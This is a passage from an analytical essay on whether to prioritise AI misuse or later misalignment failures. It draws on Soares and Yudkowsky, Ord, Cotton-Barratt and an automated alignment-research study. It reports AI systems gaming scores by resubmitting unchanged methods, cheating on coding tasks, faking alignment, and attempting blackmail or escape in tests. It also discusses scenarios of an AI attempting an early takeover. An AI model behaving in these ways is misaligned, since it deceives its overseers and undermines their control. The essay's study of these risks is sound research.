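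Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups of survivors share the same fate. If there is a 5 per cent chance that something kills every group at once, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. She also worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to last, a concern that seems especially relevant after an engineered plague.

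Survival would not guarantee recovery. Rodriguez's unfinished draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020 and published later, considers whether hunter-gatherers could regain industry. Farming began independently in several places once the climate was stable, so she expects people to rediscover it. She is less sure about industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Ancient Rome and Song dynasty China may have come close, though historians disagree about whether they lacked something essential. But survivors would have books, machines and scrap materials that their ancestors did not.

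Her best guess is that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000. She compares this with a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The risk over 10,000 years is only about 1 per cent. From this she derives a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery. She warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong, and she now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

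The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95 per cent if survivors can still reach coal easily and 90 per cent if they cannot. He therefore sees coal left in the ground as insurance. *Irrecoverable collapse* treats fuel as a more serious problem, since the first industrial societies used up much of what was easy to reach. Charcoal from wood might replace coal, but the author does not know whether this is feasible.

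These estimates cover only natural threats during the rebuilding, or only the return of industry. A rebuilt civilization would have to face nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI again, possibly with fewer resources. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that researchers rarely define "recovery", and defines it as a return to the level of technology at which a civilization could cause its own collapse, but not beyond it. By that standard, a society could recover several times and still never reach safety. The research gives good reason to doubt that a single collapse would end humanity, but much less reason to be confident about what would follow.

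### A biological threat that might not pass

The optimistic calculations would be of little use if an organism reached every group of survivors and never went away. Scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria, which no one has yet made, might be such an organism. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize them, and the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not control them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

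An ordinary epidemic slows as people become immune or keep apart, so a remote community might escape it. But mirror bacteria might persist and spread in the environment without human contact. If they also destroyed crops and wild plants, survivors would lose the farming and foraging that Rodriguez expects them to live on. A better response to the next attack would not help if the first organism were still spreading.

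The scientists are warning of a possibility, and they are uncertain about both the organism itself and the worst outcomes. Still, mirror life shows that an attacker with limited means could cause permanent harm with a weapon that spreads on its own. It doesn't show that unrecoverable misuse will come early, since Amodei thinks AI would have to become far more capable before it could speed up the work much.

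80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that people could use AI-developed weapons to cause human extinction. Its main concern is engineered pathogens, but it also discusses technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Physicists worked out the theory of nuclear weapons only 12 years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Ord put the existential risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30. The article says cyberattacks are unlikely to be existential by themselves, though one could set off nuclear weapons or give a group what it needed to make a pathogen.

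Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would provide and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, rather than whether an AI system escapes control. If someone can build a weapon that no one can survive, it matters little to the victims whether a person or an AI system chose to use it. An AI system might still be more dangerous if the weapon left survivors, because it could hunt them down, whereas a human attacker might be among the dead.

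### Attacks by weak actors and control by powerful ones

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that "misuse" covers two very different threats. One is that weak actors become able to do far more damage. His standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to make a biological weapon it could not otherwise have made. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make one and failed. This threat is serious only where AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The other is that people who already have power use AI to gain much more of it. A national leader might overthrow the constitution and set up a permanent totalitarian regime, or the head of an AI company might become dictator of the world.

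Hope of recovering from a terrorist attack rests largely on people the terrorists do not control, but a dictator would try to control those people too. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems did these jobs, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. Keep The Future Human warns that advanced AI could let governments or private interests monitor and manipulate whole populations, and could weaken elections and public debate until something else replaced democracy. A regime with these tools might find its opponents before they could organize.

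Dictatorships have also ended when the ruler died or a foreign army defeated them. AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's policies, and a worldwide regime would have no foreign rivals. Such a regime might not last forever, since its leaders might quarrel or its AI systems might fail. A dictatorship in one country would be easier to remove while other countries stayed free. But people could not count on correcting the mistake, because whoever was in control would be working to prevent it, much as an AI would after a takeover.

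The reply therefore applies to most attacks by weak actors, but not to a lasting seizure of power. That exception alone doesn't justify dealing with misuse first, because it isn't clear that a worldwide seizure of power would come before an AI takeover. But smaller steps toward a seizure of power could come much sooner. A government can use far weaker AI to watch dissidents, and that government may be harder to remove by the time better systems are available.

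The two threats also call for different precautions. Developers can train a model to refuse help with weapons, or remove dangerous knowledge from its training data. Shlegeris argues that such measures do little to stop a company's chief executive or a government that takes over the model. He wants more people to know what AI companies are doing, so that a small group cannot gain power in secret, and he wants better protection against theft and misuse by insiders. One commenter pointed out that even strong security doesn't help if the people misusing the system are fully authorized to use it.

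Another commenter thought refusals could still hinder a chief executive attempting a takeover. If the ordinary model reliably refused to help, the executive would need a version without those limits, and the company could require several people to approve access to it. This requirement might work inside a company, but it would offer little protection if a government lawfully took control and decided who could use the system. Shlegeris worries that people will present their work against terrorists as if it addressed all misuse, and so neglect the danger from those already in power.

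### How a recoverable catastrophe could increase later risks

Even if people rebuilt everything an attack destroyed, they might be less able to deal with the next danger. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* considers war perhaps the most concerning way for misuse to cause a permanent loss of human potential. Countries have often used new technologies destructively in war, and AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons may be feasible soon. 80,000 Hours estimates a 1 in 3 chance of a war between great powers before 2050. It also cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute finding that an arms race can be destabilizing before anyone deploys the new weapons, because one state may act on the belief that another already has them.

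An AI-assisted attack could start such a war if a government blamed the wrong country. It could also leave states less willing to share information or accept inspections, which they would need to do to slow dangerous AI development together. Ord describes how mistrust between great powers complicated the argument over the origins of Covid. Institutions that took decades to build can also disappear much faster. Ord recalls that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and many experts had to find other careers just as the danger was rising.

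Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that misuse leads to a great-power war, and that such a war would raise the later risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent. Preventing the war would then reduce existential risk by one percentage point (20 per cent of five), even if humanity was certain to recover from the war itself. These invented figures illustrate how a recoverable disaster can matter for the long-term future.

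A terrible attack might also make the transition to powerful AI safer, by persuading governments to put strict controls on AI or by destroying so much industry that nobody could train large models for decades. But the response to Covid gives little reason to expect a wise one here, and a war would give each side a strong motive to build powerful AI before its enemy did. An attack therefore seems more likely to harm cooperation than to make the transition safer, although nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either.

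### The people who would not recover

A catastrophe is called recoverable if civilization can recover from it, but it might still kill hundreds of millions of people. A health minister who neglected an engineered plague because the survivors would rebuild would be failing the people she was supposed to protect.

80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* links the importance of recovery to Parfit's view that the loss of all future generations would be far worse than the deaths of 99 per cent of people alive. On that view, even a small difference in the chance of extinction can outweigh an enormous number of deaths. But if only people alive today count, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of them is almost as bad as one that kills everybody, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

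But misalignment could still deserve more attention even if we count only people alive today. Ord estimates a 1 in 10 risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. If we assume, for simplicity, that every existential catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected deaths are 800 million from unaligned AI and about 267 million from engineered pandemics. A recoverable plague that killed a billion people would need a probability of more than 50 per cent to make up the difference. On these numbers, misalignment is the greater danger because it is so likely to kill everyone.

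Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 1 in 100 gets a different result. Their expected loss is 80 million deaths among people alive today, the same as from an 8 per cent chance of the billion-death plague. If survival would allow another 800 billion people to live, and their lives count equally, the expected loss from misalignment rises to about 8 billion lives, more than the plague would take even if it were certain. The less likely someone thinks a misalignment catastrophe is, the more the reply depends on how much weight they give to future generations.

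Some philosophers would not count those 800 billion lives at all. They think it is bad to create someone with a miserable life, but not good in itself to create someone with a happy one. On this view, the main thing wrong with extinction may be the harm to the people who die. Ord's book offers other reasons to prevent it, such as a debt to the past generations who built human knowledge and prosperity, but these might not make extinction so much worse than a recoverable plague. A permanent dictatorship would still be terrible on this view, because generation after generation would have to live under it.

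## The reply that a later failure matters no less for being later

Another reply to the misuse-first view is that coming later doesn't make a failure less important or mean that work on it can wait. People who make this reply can still accept that misuse will come first.

### Importance and urgency

The importance of preventing a catastrophe depends on its expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by how much it would destroy. The date is not part of this calculation. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction in 2045 is about as bad as a 10 per cent chance in 2030, apart from the fifteen years of life in between.

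Urgency depends on when work has to start. If a failure is *T* years away and preparing for it takes *D* years, the work can wait *T* − *D* years. Suppose serious misuse is two years away and a developer needs six months to build safeguards. The developer can wait 18 months. If abrupt misgeneralization is ten years away but the research takes twelve, the researchers are already two years late, even though their problem arrives eight years after misuse does. A later date does reduce urgency. If misgeneralization were fifteen years away instead, the researchers could wait three years.

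In practice nobody knows *T*. Suppose the failure is equally likely to come in 6, 11, 16 or 21 years, and the research takes ten. Researchers who start today will be ready in three of the four cases. Waiting two years would lower their chance of being ready from 75 to 50 per cent, because they would not be ready for a failure in year 11. This is true even though the average arrival date is 13.5 years away, three and a half years longer than the research takes. The calculation assumes that research done now is as useful as research done nearer the time, which people also dispute.

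### How Soares and Yudkowsky make the argument

Soares first made the argument about priorities within AI safety. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he goes through about a dozen proposals and asks whether each would keep an AI system pointed at its intended aim after the sharp left turn. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting something. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably pursue even a much simpler aim, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. He compares the field to pandemic specialists who ignore the worst outbreaks and spend most of their effort promoting healthier food, though he admits the analogy is imperfect.

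Misuse comes up only briefly in the post. Soares says that people who locate the problem in a bad goal, or in "letting bad people control it", seem to him to be walking into razor blades. He explains why in his earlier post on the sharp left turn. He thinks it is harder to work out how to aim a very powerful AI system at all than to decide where to aim it. If nobody can aim it, a dictator can't either, and keeping it away from him won't make it safe. This is a good answer to people who mainly fear a dictator with a superintelligence, but it doesn't address the fear of a terrorist with a chatbot, because much weaker systems already follow instructions well enough to be useful.

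Soares also thinks the work will take a very long time. By his count, three to six researchers were studying basic confusions about how minds and goals work. At the previous decade's rate of progress, he expected such research to need a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI system, though early breakthroughs or fifty researchers might shorten that. If he is even roughly right, the work is decades late, and a few years' difference between the two dangers hardly affects when it should start. However, the century is a guess, made in 2022, about how long a handful of people would take. Soares calls the problem itself "normally hard" and thinks hardly anyone is trying to solve it.

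In 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. An online supplement, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, accepts that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats and says, "We aren't saying that other issues should be ignored." Soares and Yudkowsky consider superintelligence uniquely pressing, partly because investors are spending tens of billions of dollars on AI and are not doing the same to create superviruses. They also argue that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. They compare it to imaginary nuclear power plants that become more profitable as their uranium becomes more enriched, until at some unknown level they ignite the atmosphere.

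They also don't accept that the later failure is far away. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Someone who finds this forecast much too confident can still agree that the problem is just as important if it comes later, but will see less need to hurry.

In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares and Yudkowsky also criticize campaigners who privately fear superintelligence but talk to politicians about AI-assisted terrorists because it sounds less strange. They say the two problems need quite different remedies, although "There isn't zero overlap", and that years of such lobbying have produced nothing that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Soares recalls dinners where other guests brought up terrorists and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving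 AI within three years. These anecdotes come from people with a strong view, and they are better evidence about how to talk to politicians than about how to divide a research budget.

Soares and Yudkowsky now want a halt to frontier AI development. On their view, the preparation time *D* includes the years it takes to persuade governments and negotiate an agreement, as well as any time for research.

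### Knowing when to switch

Anyone who plans to deal with misuse now and abrupt misgeneralization later needs to know when to start on the second. Developers can track the growing danger of misuse by testing whether each new model fills in more of the steps to a weapon than the last one did, and they can tighten their safeguards accordingly. But smaller failures may not precede abrupt misgeneralization and warn them that it is coming.

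*Will there be warning shots?*, another of the book's online answers, gives a reason to expect this. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. If a system almost strong enough to overpower people does nothing threatening, its operators could not tell from this whether its aims are fine and will stay fine, whether it is waiting for a better opportunity, or whether its aims will fail only when it becomes slightly more capable.

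Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there have been warnings. They list AI systems that cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims, and attempted blackmail or escape in laboratory tests. They recall that in about 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When this happened, the incidents were rare and took place in contrived settings, so people could explain them away. When a more competent attempt comes, it may seem like old news.

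A misuse disaster could even bring the later failure closer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger had always been the wrong people using AI, and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have recognized the trick. Either response would speed up work on more powerful systems, while the disaster itself would seem to confirm the misuse-first view.

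But a disaster can also help a cause it has little to do with. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, though Iraq had little connection with the attacks. Politicians already worried about superintelligence might use a smaller AI disaster to get its development banned. This would require people in government to have prepared, so even a plan that relies on a warning needs some early work.

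*Warning shots for AI existential risk* looks at several possible warnings, including AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none of them will produce an adequate response. A plan to wait for a warning needs three things to go right. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a serious incident comes before the final failure, a 50 per cent chance that governments and companies then draw the right lesson, and a 50 per cent chance that enough time remains to act on it. The plan then has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, chance of working. These figures are invented, but they show why expecting something alarming to happen first isn't enough.

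Critics doubt the failure will be so abrupt. Google DeepMind's safety strategy assumes that capabilities will grow without sharp jumps. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed AI would go quickly from seeming safe to causing disaster. The post considers this assumption weaker now, because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others, and because progress may be slow or stall. A system with uneven abilities might attempt something harmful before it is able to succeed.

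An AI system might also have a reason to attempt a takeover early. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a system that has only a 10 per cent chance of taking over but expects more powerful systems to replace it soon. Such a system might act at once because it will never get a better chance, and its failure would warn everyone else. The unauthorized agent actions of 2026 also make it harder to argue that people will see no warning signs before a catastrophe, whatever those incidents reveal about the systems' aims.

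These criticisms cast more doubt on the missing signal in Soares's scenario than on the danger, because the missing signal depends mostly on the jump in capabilities. A system could gain its abilities over several years and still take over if alignment methods gradually became less effective and nobody stopped it. If the critics are right, people will have a better chance of noticing the problem in time, but they will still have to decide in advance what evidence would make them switch, and switch early enough to finish the work.

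### A failure with no second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures by trying again. Some projects don't offer that chance, and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes as an example. The United States approved the Mars Observer mission in 1984, launched the probe in 1992 and spent $813 million on it. Contact ended after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked during the long flight past a valve that nobody could reach to replace, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted.

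Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a space agency can at least try again with a few more years and several hundred million dollars. If the book is right, losing control of a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where AI systems become able to kill everyone if they prefer to. Researchers have to align a system before that point, and their work has to hold after it, under conditions they could not test. They can approximate those conditions. For example, they might convince a weaker system that it could seize control and then train it not to, but the system would not really have that power. Proposals for several superintelligences to police one another have the same problem. People can try the arrangement with weaker systems, but the first full test would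 put everyone's life at risk.

This argument supports early work because all the learning has to happen before the failure. A funder with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to spend more in advance on failures that would be final, including the worst kinds of misuse, such as a release of mirror bacteria that killed everyone.

A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes an influential answer from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of moving between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand by trial and error on systems that can't yet kill anyone.

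The two sides therefore disagree about how closely the last safe systems will resemble the first dangerous ones. If abilities grow gradually, yesterday's system is a good guide to today's, and the first critical attempt resembles the thousands before it. If abilities jump, as Soares expects, what researchers learned from the safe systems may not apply to the dangerous ones. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that even if people can study clumsy attempts by weaker systems, a system that is 95 per cent sure of winning faces a new situation and may act in a way that earlier systems never did.

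Engineers do sometimes succeed when lives depend on it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the ground in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every component. They contrast this with AI companies, which tend to retrain a model until unwanted behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. That comparison suggests early research would need to help people understand AI systems well enough to learn from the small failures they do see.

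In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) counts what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open. This seems right, because nobody disputes that extinction would be final, and the practical value of the single-attempt argument depends almost entirely on how much people can learn before the attempt.

### Bostrom's preferred order of arrival

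In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of machines far more intelligent than humans, Nick Bostrom compared the two kinds of danger by asking in what order humanity should want powerful technologies to arrive. A safe superintelligence could help people manage the risks from other technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, for example by designing defences or preventing accidents. But a civilization that had learned to handle nanotechnology would still have to face superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that, other things being equal, superintelligence should come first.

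Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and the other technologies together carry 5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the other danger, so the total risk is 10 per cent. If the other technologies come first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5 per cent.

Bostrom recognized that this assumes superintelligence would be equally risky whenever people built it. Extra years would give researchers time to make it safer. In the example, the later arrival is better if those years cut the risk from 10 per cent to less than about 5.3 per cent. So the argument does not show that people should hurry to build it.

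Aligning a superintelligence might help against misuse, but preventing misuse would not help solve the alignment problem. A funder who could solve only one of the two would therefore have a reason to choose alignment, even if misuse came first.

Help from aligned superintelligence may arrive too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that such a system could solve some of the challenges that rapid AI progress will create, but points out that others will come before it exists. Some solutions also become impossible if people wait. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards. Institutions that change slowly also need to start early.

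On the misuse-first view, AI-assisted biological attacks are among these early challenges, because they need only a fairly weak AI system and could happen before there is a superintelligence to stop them. Bostrom's asymmetry therefore counts against the misuse-first view only for dangers that arrive around the same time as superintelligence or later, such as weapons that only very advanced AI could design, and it is not a reason to leave next year's model without safeguards.

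It also matters whose instructions an aligned superintelligence follows. One that obeyed a dictator would solve the alignment problem and still enable the worst misuse. Bostrom's argument depends on a superintelligence that is safe for humanity as a whole, which requires more than keeping its aims as its developers intended.

### Whether AI researchers could do the later work

Many people expect AI systems to do much of the later safety research. If they are right, human researchers could concentrate on misuse for now and leave abrupt misgeneralization to these faster and cheaper systems. Automation would shorten *D*, so the work could start later.

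*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), written partly at Anthropic, tested how well AI agents could reduce ten known failures in a small, openly available model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator, then used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress.

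The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed on each benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks:

(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks for the same failure. A method that brought no improvement on any one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

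For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the untrained model in almost all of the longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

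The comparison was uneven because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it was. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct contest. The cost is still striking, since an agent used about $4 of computing an hour and Chen and colleagues paid each person $150.

Automation would eventually require one AI system to align a more capable one, and a smaller experiment comes closer to that. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet's best solution used only about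 2,400 training examples.

These experiments all dealt with failures that people had already seen. The agents made progress because they received a score after every attempt, and someone had to know what the failure looked like to write the benchmarks. The unseen benchmark tested whether a method would work on new examples of a familiar problem, and methods optimized against only one benchmark did not generalize well even to those. Abrupt misgeneralization would have no benchmark if it appeared only when a system became much more capable, and a model 4.7 times as large as a very small one is still far less capable than that.

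Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say agents have nothing to improve on when a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a forecaster on past generations of AI systems to predict which new failures the next generation will show. This could work well if failures develop gradually, but it would help least in Soares's scenario, where earlier systems give little indication of what will happen.

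The agents could also mislead the people relying on them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report as successes came from cheating, but they warn that an AI system trained to put more weight on its score might hide its cheating better.

Automated research could go wrong even if the agents doing it are honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had made it safe. The risk comes from tasks whose results are hard to judge, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a benchmark could score. Research into whether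 a system's aims will survive a large increase in its abilities is harder to judge.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI system able to help with safety research would probably help at least as much with making AI more powerful. If safety research needs twelve years and the failure is ten years away, the research finishes two years late. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, safety research needs six years and the failure is five years away, so the research still finishes one year late. Automation creates spare time in this example only if it speeds up safety research more than it hastens the failure, either on its own or because developers deliberately use it that way.

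Soares also thinks that the first AI systems able to understand the mind of another very advanced one might be systems that have already taken the sharp left turn. People would then have to trust these systems before solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ngo suggests instead that AI systems could become superhuman scientists before they pursue goals coherently. If he is right, there could be a period when they are both capable enough to help and safe.

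Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. People have already done much of their part for deception and sycophancy. For abrupt misgeneralization, someone would first have to work out what to measure in systems that still behave well, and there is no sign in the experiments so far that AI agents can do that alone.

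## How much an earlier date should count

Someone can accept that a later failure matters as much as an earlier one and still have reasons to work on the earlier one first. They may understand it better, and nobody can work on it once it has happened. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out how much such reasons should count.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

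Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), a paper for the Global Priorities Project. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. She couldn't have known this when she started, but she would have wasted less effort if she had waited until she knew more.

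When AI research shifted from game-playing agents to language models, anyone who had designed safety methods around the older systems had to find out how much still applied.

Ord also gives several reasons to start early. One is course setting, which means checking an effort's overall direction and changing it if it's wrong. The sooner people correct a mistake, the more of their later work benefits. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organization run better, also helps for longer if it comes early. Growth can have an even larger effect. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

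Ord's last reason is serial depth, the number of steps that people must complete one after another. If a research problem has four such steps that take two years each, it takes eight years whether ten researchers work on it or a thousand. Ord is least certain about this reason, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. Soares's view of alignment implies a much longer sequence, and if Soares is right, serial depth would be a strong reason to start on abrupt misgeneralization now.

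Ord guessed that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly general preparation, followed by more research on particular risks. He allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to it and give a new movement something concrete to raise money for.

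This advice depended on Ord's estimate that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based that estimate on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. In 2026, the decade of preparation is over and 2040 is only 14 years away, so the case for delaying specific research is much weaker than when he made it.

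Nearsightedness is still a reason to favour direct work on misuse. A developer can have biologists test whether today's model helps them with a dangerous procedure, whereas nobody has a system that has gone through abrupt misgeneralization. But training researchers is useful even if nobody yet knows exactly what they will have to solve. A funder could follow Ord's reasoning by paying now for both misuse safeguards and the training of people who will work on the later problem.

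### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned some of these considerations into a formula. He compared preparing for roughly human-level AI that arrived within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrived 20 to 70 years later, rather than comparing misuse with misalignment. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later date much more likely. He argued that preparing for early AI might still be the better use of effort, because so little time would remain for anyone else to do it.

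The argument assumes we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose solving it could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the amount required. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success from zero to one third. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it to two thirds, but takes ten times as much additional work. The chance of success therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the total work.

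So one more unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. In the example, an extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.14 percentage points if the total is 100, but by only 0.014 points if it is 1,000. The gain is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the relevant work people will have done by the time they need the solution, including work nobody has started yet.

Cotton-Barratt then makes two adjustments. He multiplies the gain by *n*, which measures how useful work done now is after allowing for nearsightedness, and by *p*, the probability that people will face the problem at all. The value *v* of an extra unit of work is therefore proportional to *p* × *n* ÷ *r*. Dividing the value for early AI by the value for late AI gives:

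v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours work on early AI. The last ratio is inverted because each extra unit of work is less valuable when more total work is done. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate all three ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early AI against late AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
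| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of present work for each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work for late AI against early AI | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely, because the later problem would get ten times as much work.

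The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying together the lowest figures for each ratio gives about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion, and he was reluctant to take the results at face value.

### When work attracts more work

The formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, because a good early paper can bring in researchers who write more papers. He therefore built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which work grows exponentially and all the growth comes from work already done. If someone increases the total so far by 1 per cent, then until the solution is needed, the total will stay 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

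With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the final total is large or small. The date of arrival then drops out of the calculation. What matters is how much work people have already done, which Cotton-Barratt calls *h*, because one extra unit is a larger percentage of a small field than of a big one:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

His colleagues' estimates of the second ratio ranged from 1 to 10, with a median of 3, so the late problem had already received about three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

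Cotton-Barratt chose the two models because they err in opposite directions, and he expected the truth to lie between them. The models gave him some reason to think people were doing too little about early AI. He was more confident that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an average opportunity in the other.

He also concluded that work on the distant problem was useful mainly because it attracted attention and further work. This fits Ord's advice to recruit first and do specialist research later. It also gives people who want to prepare for abrupt misgeneralization a reason to care about how many researchers they bring in, as well as what they discover.

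### Applying the formula to misuse and abrupt misgeneralization

AI can't arrive both early and late, but the world can face both misuse and abrupt misgeneralization. An appendix to Cotton-Barratt's paper extends the formula to two such separate risks. The probabilities in the extended formula already account for the chance that an earlier catastrophe ends everything first, because they are not conditional on reaching the later danger.

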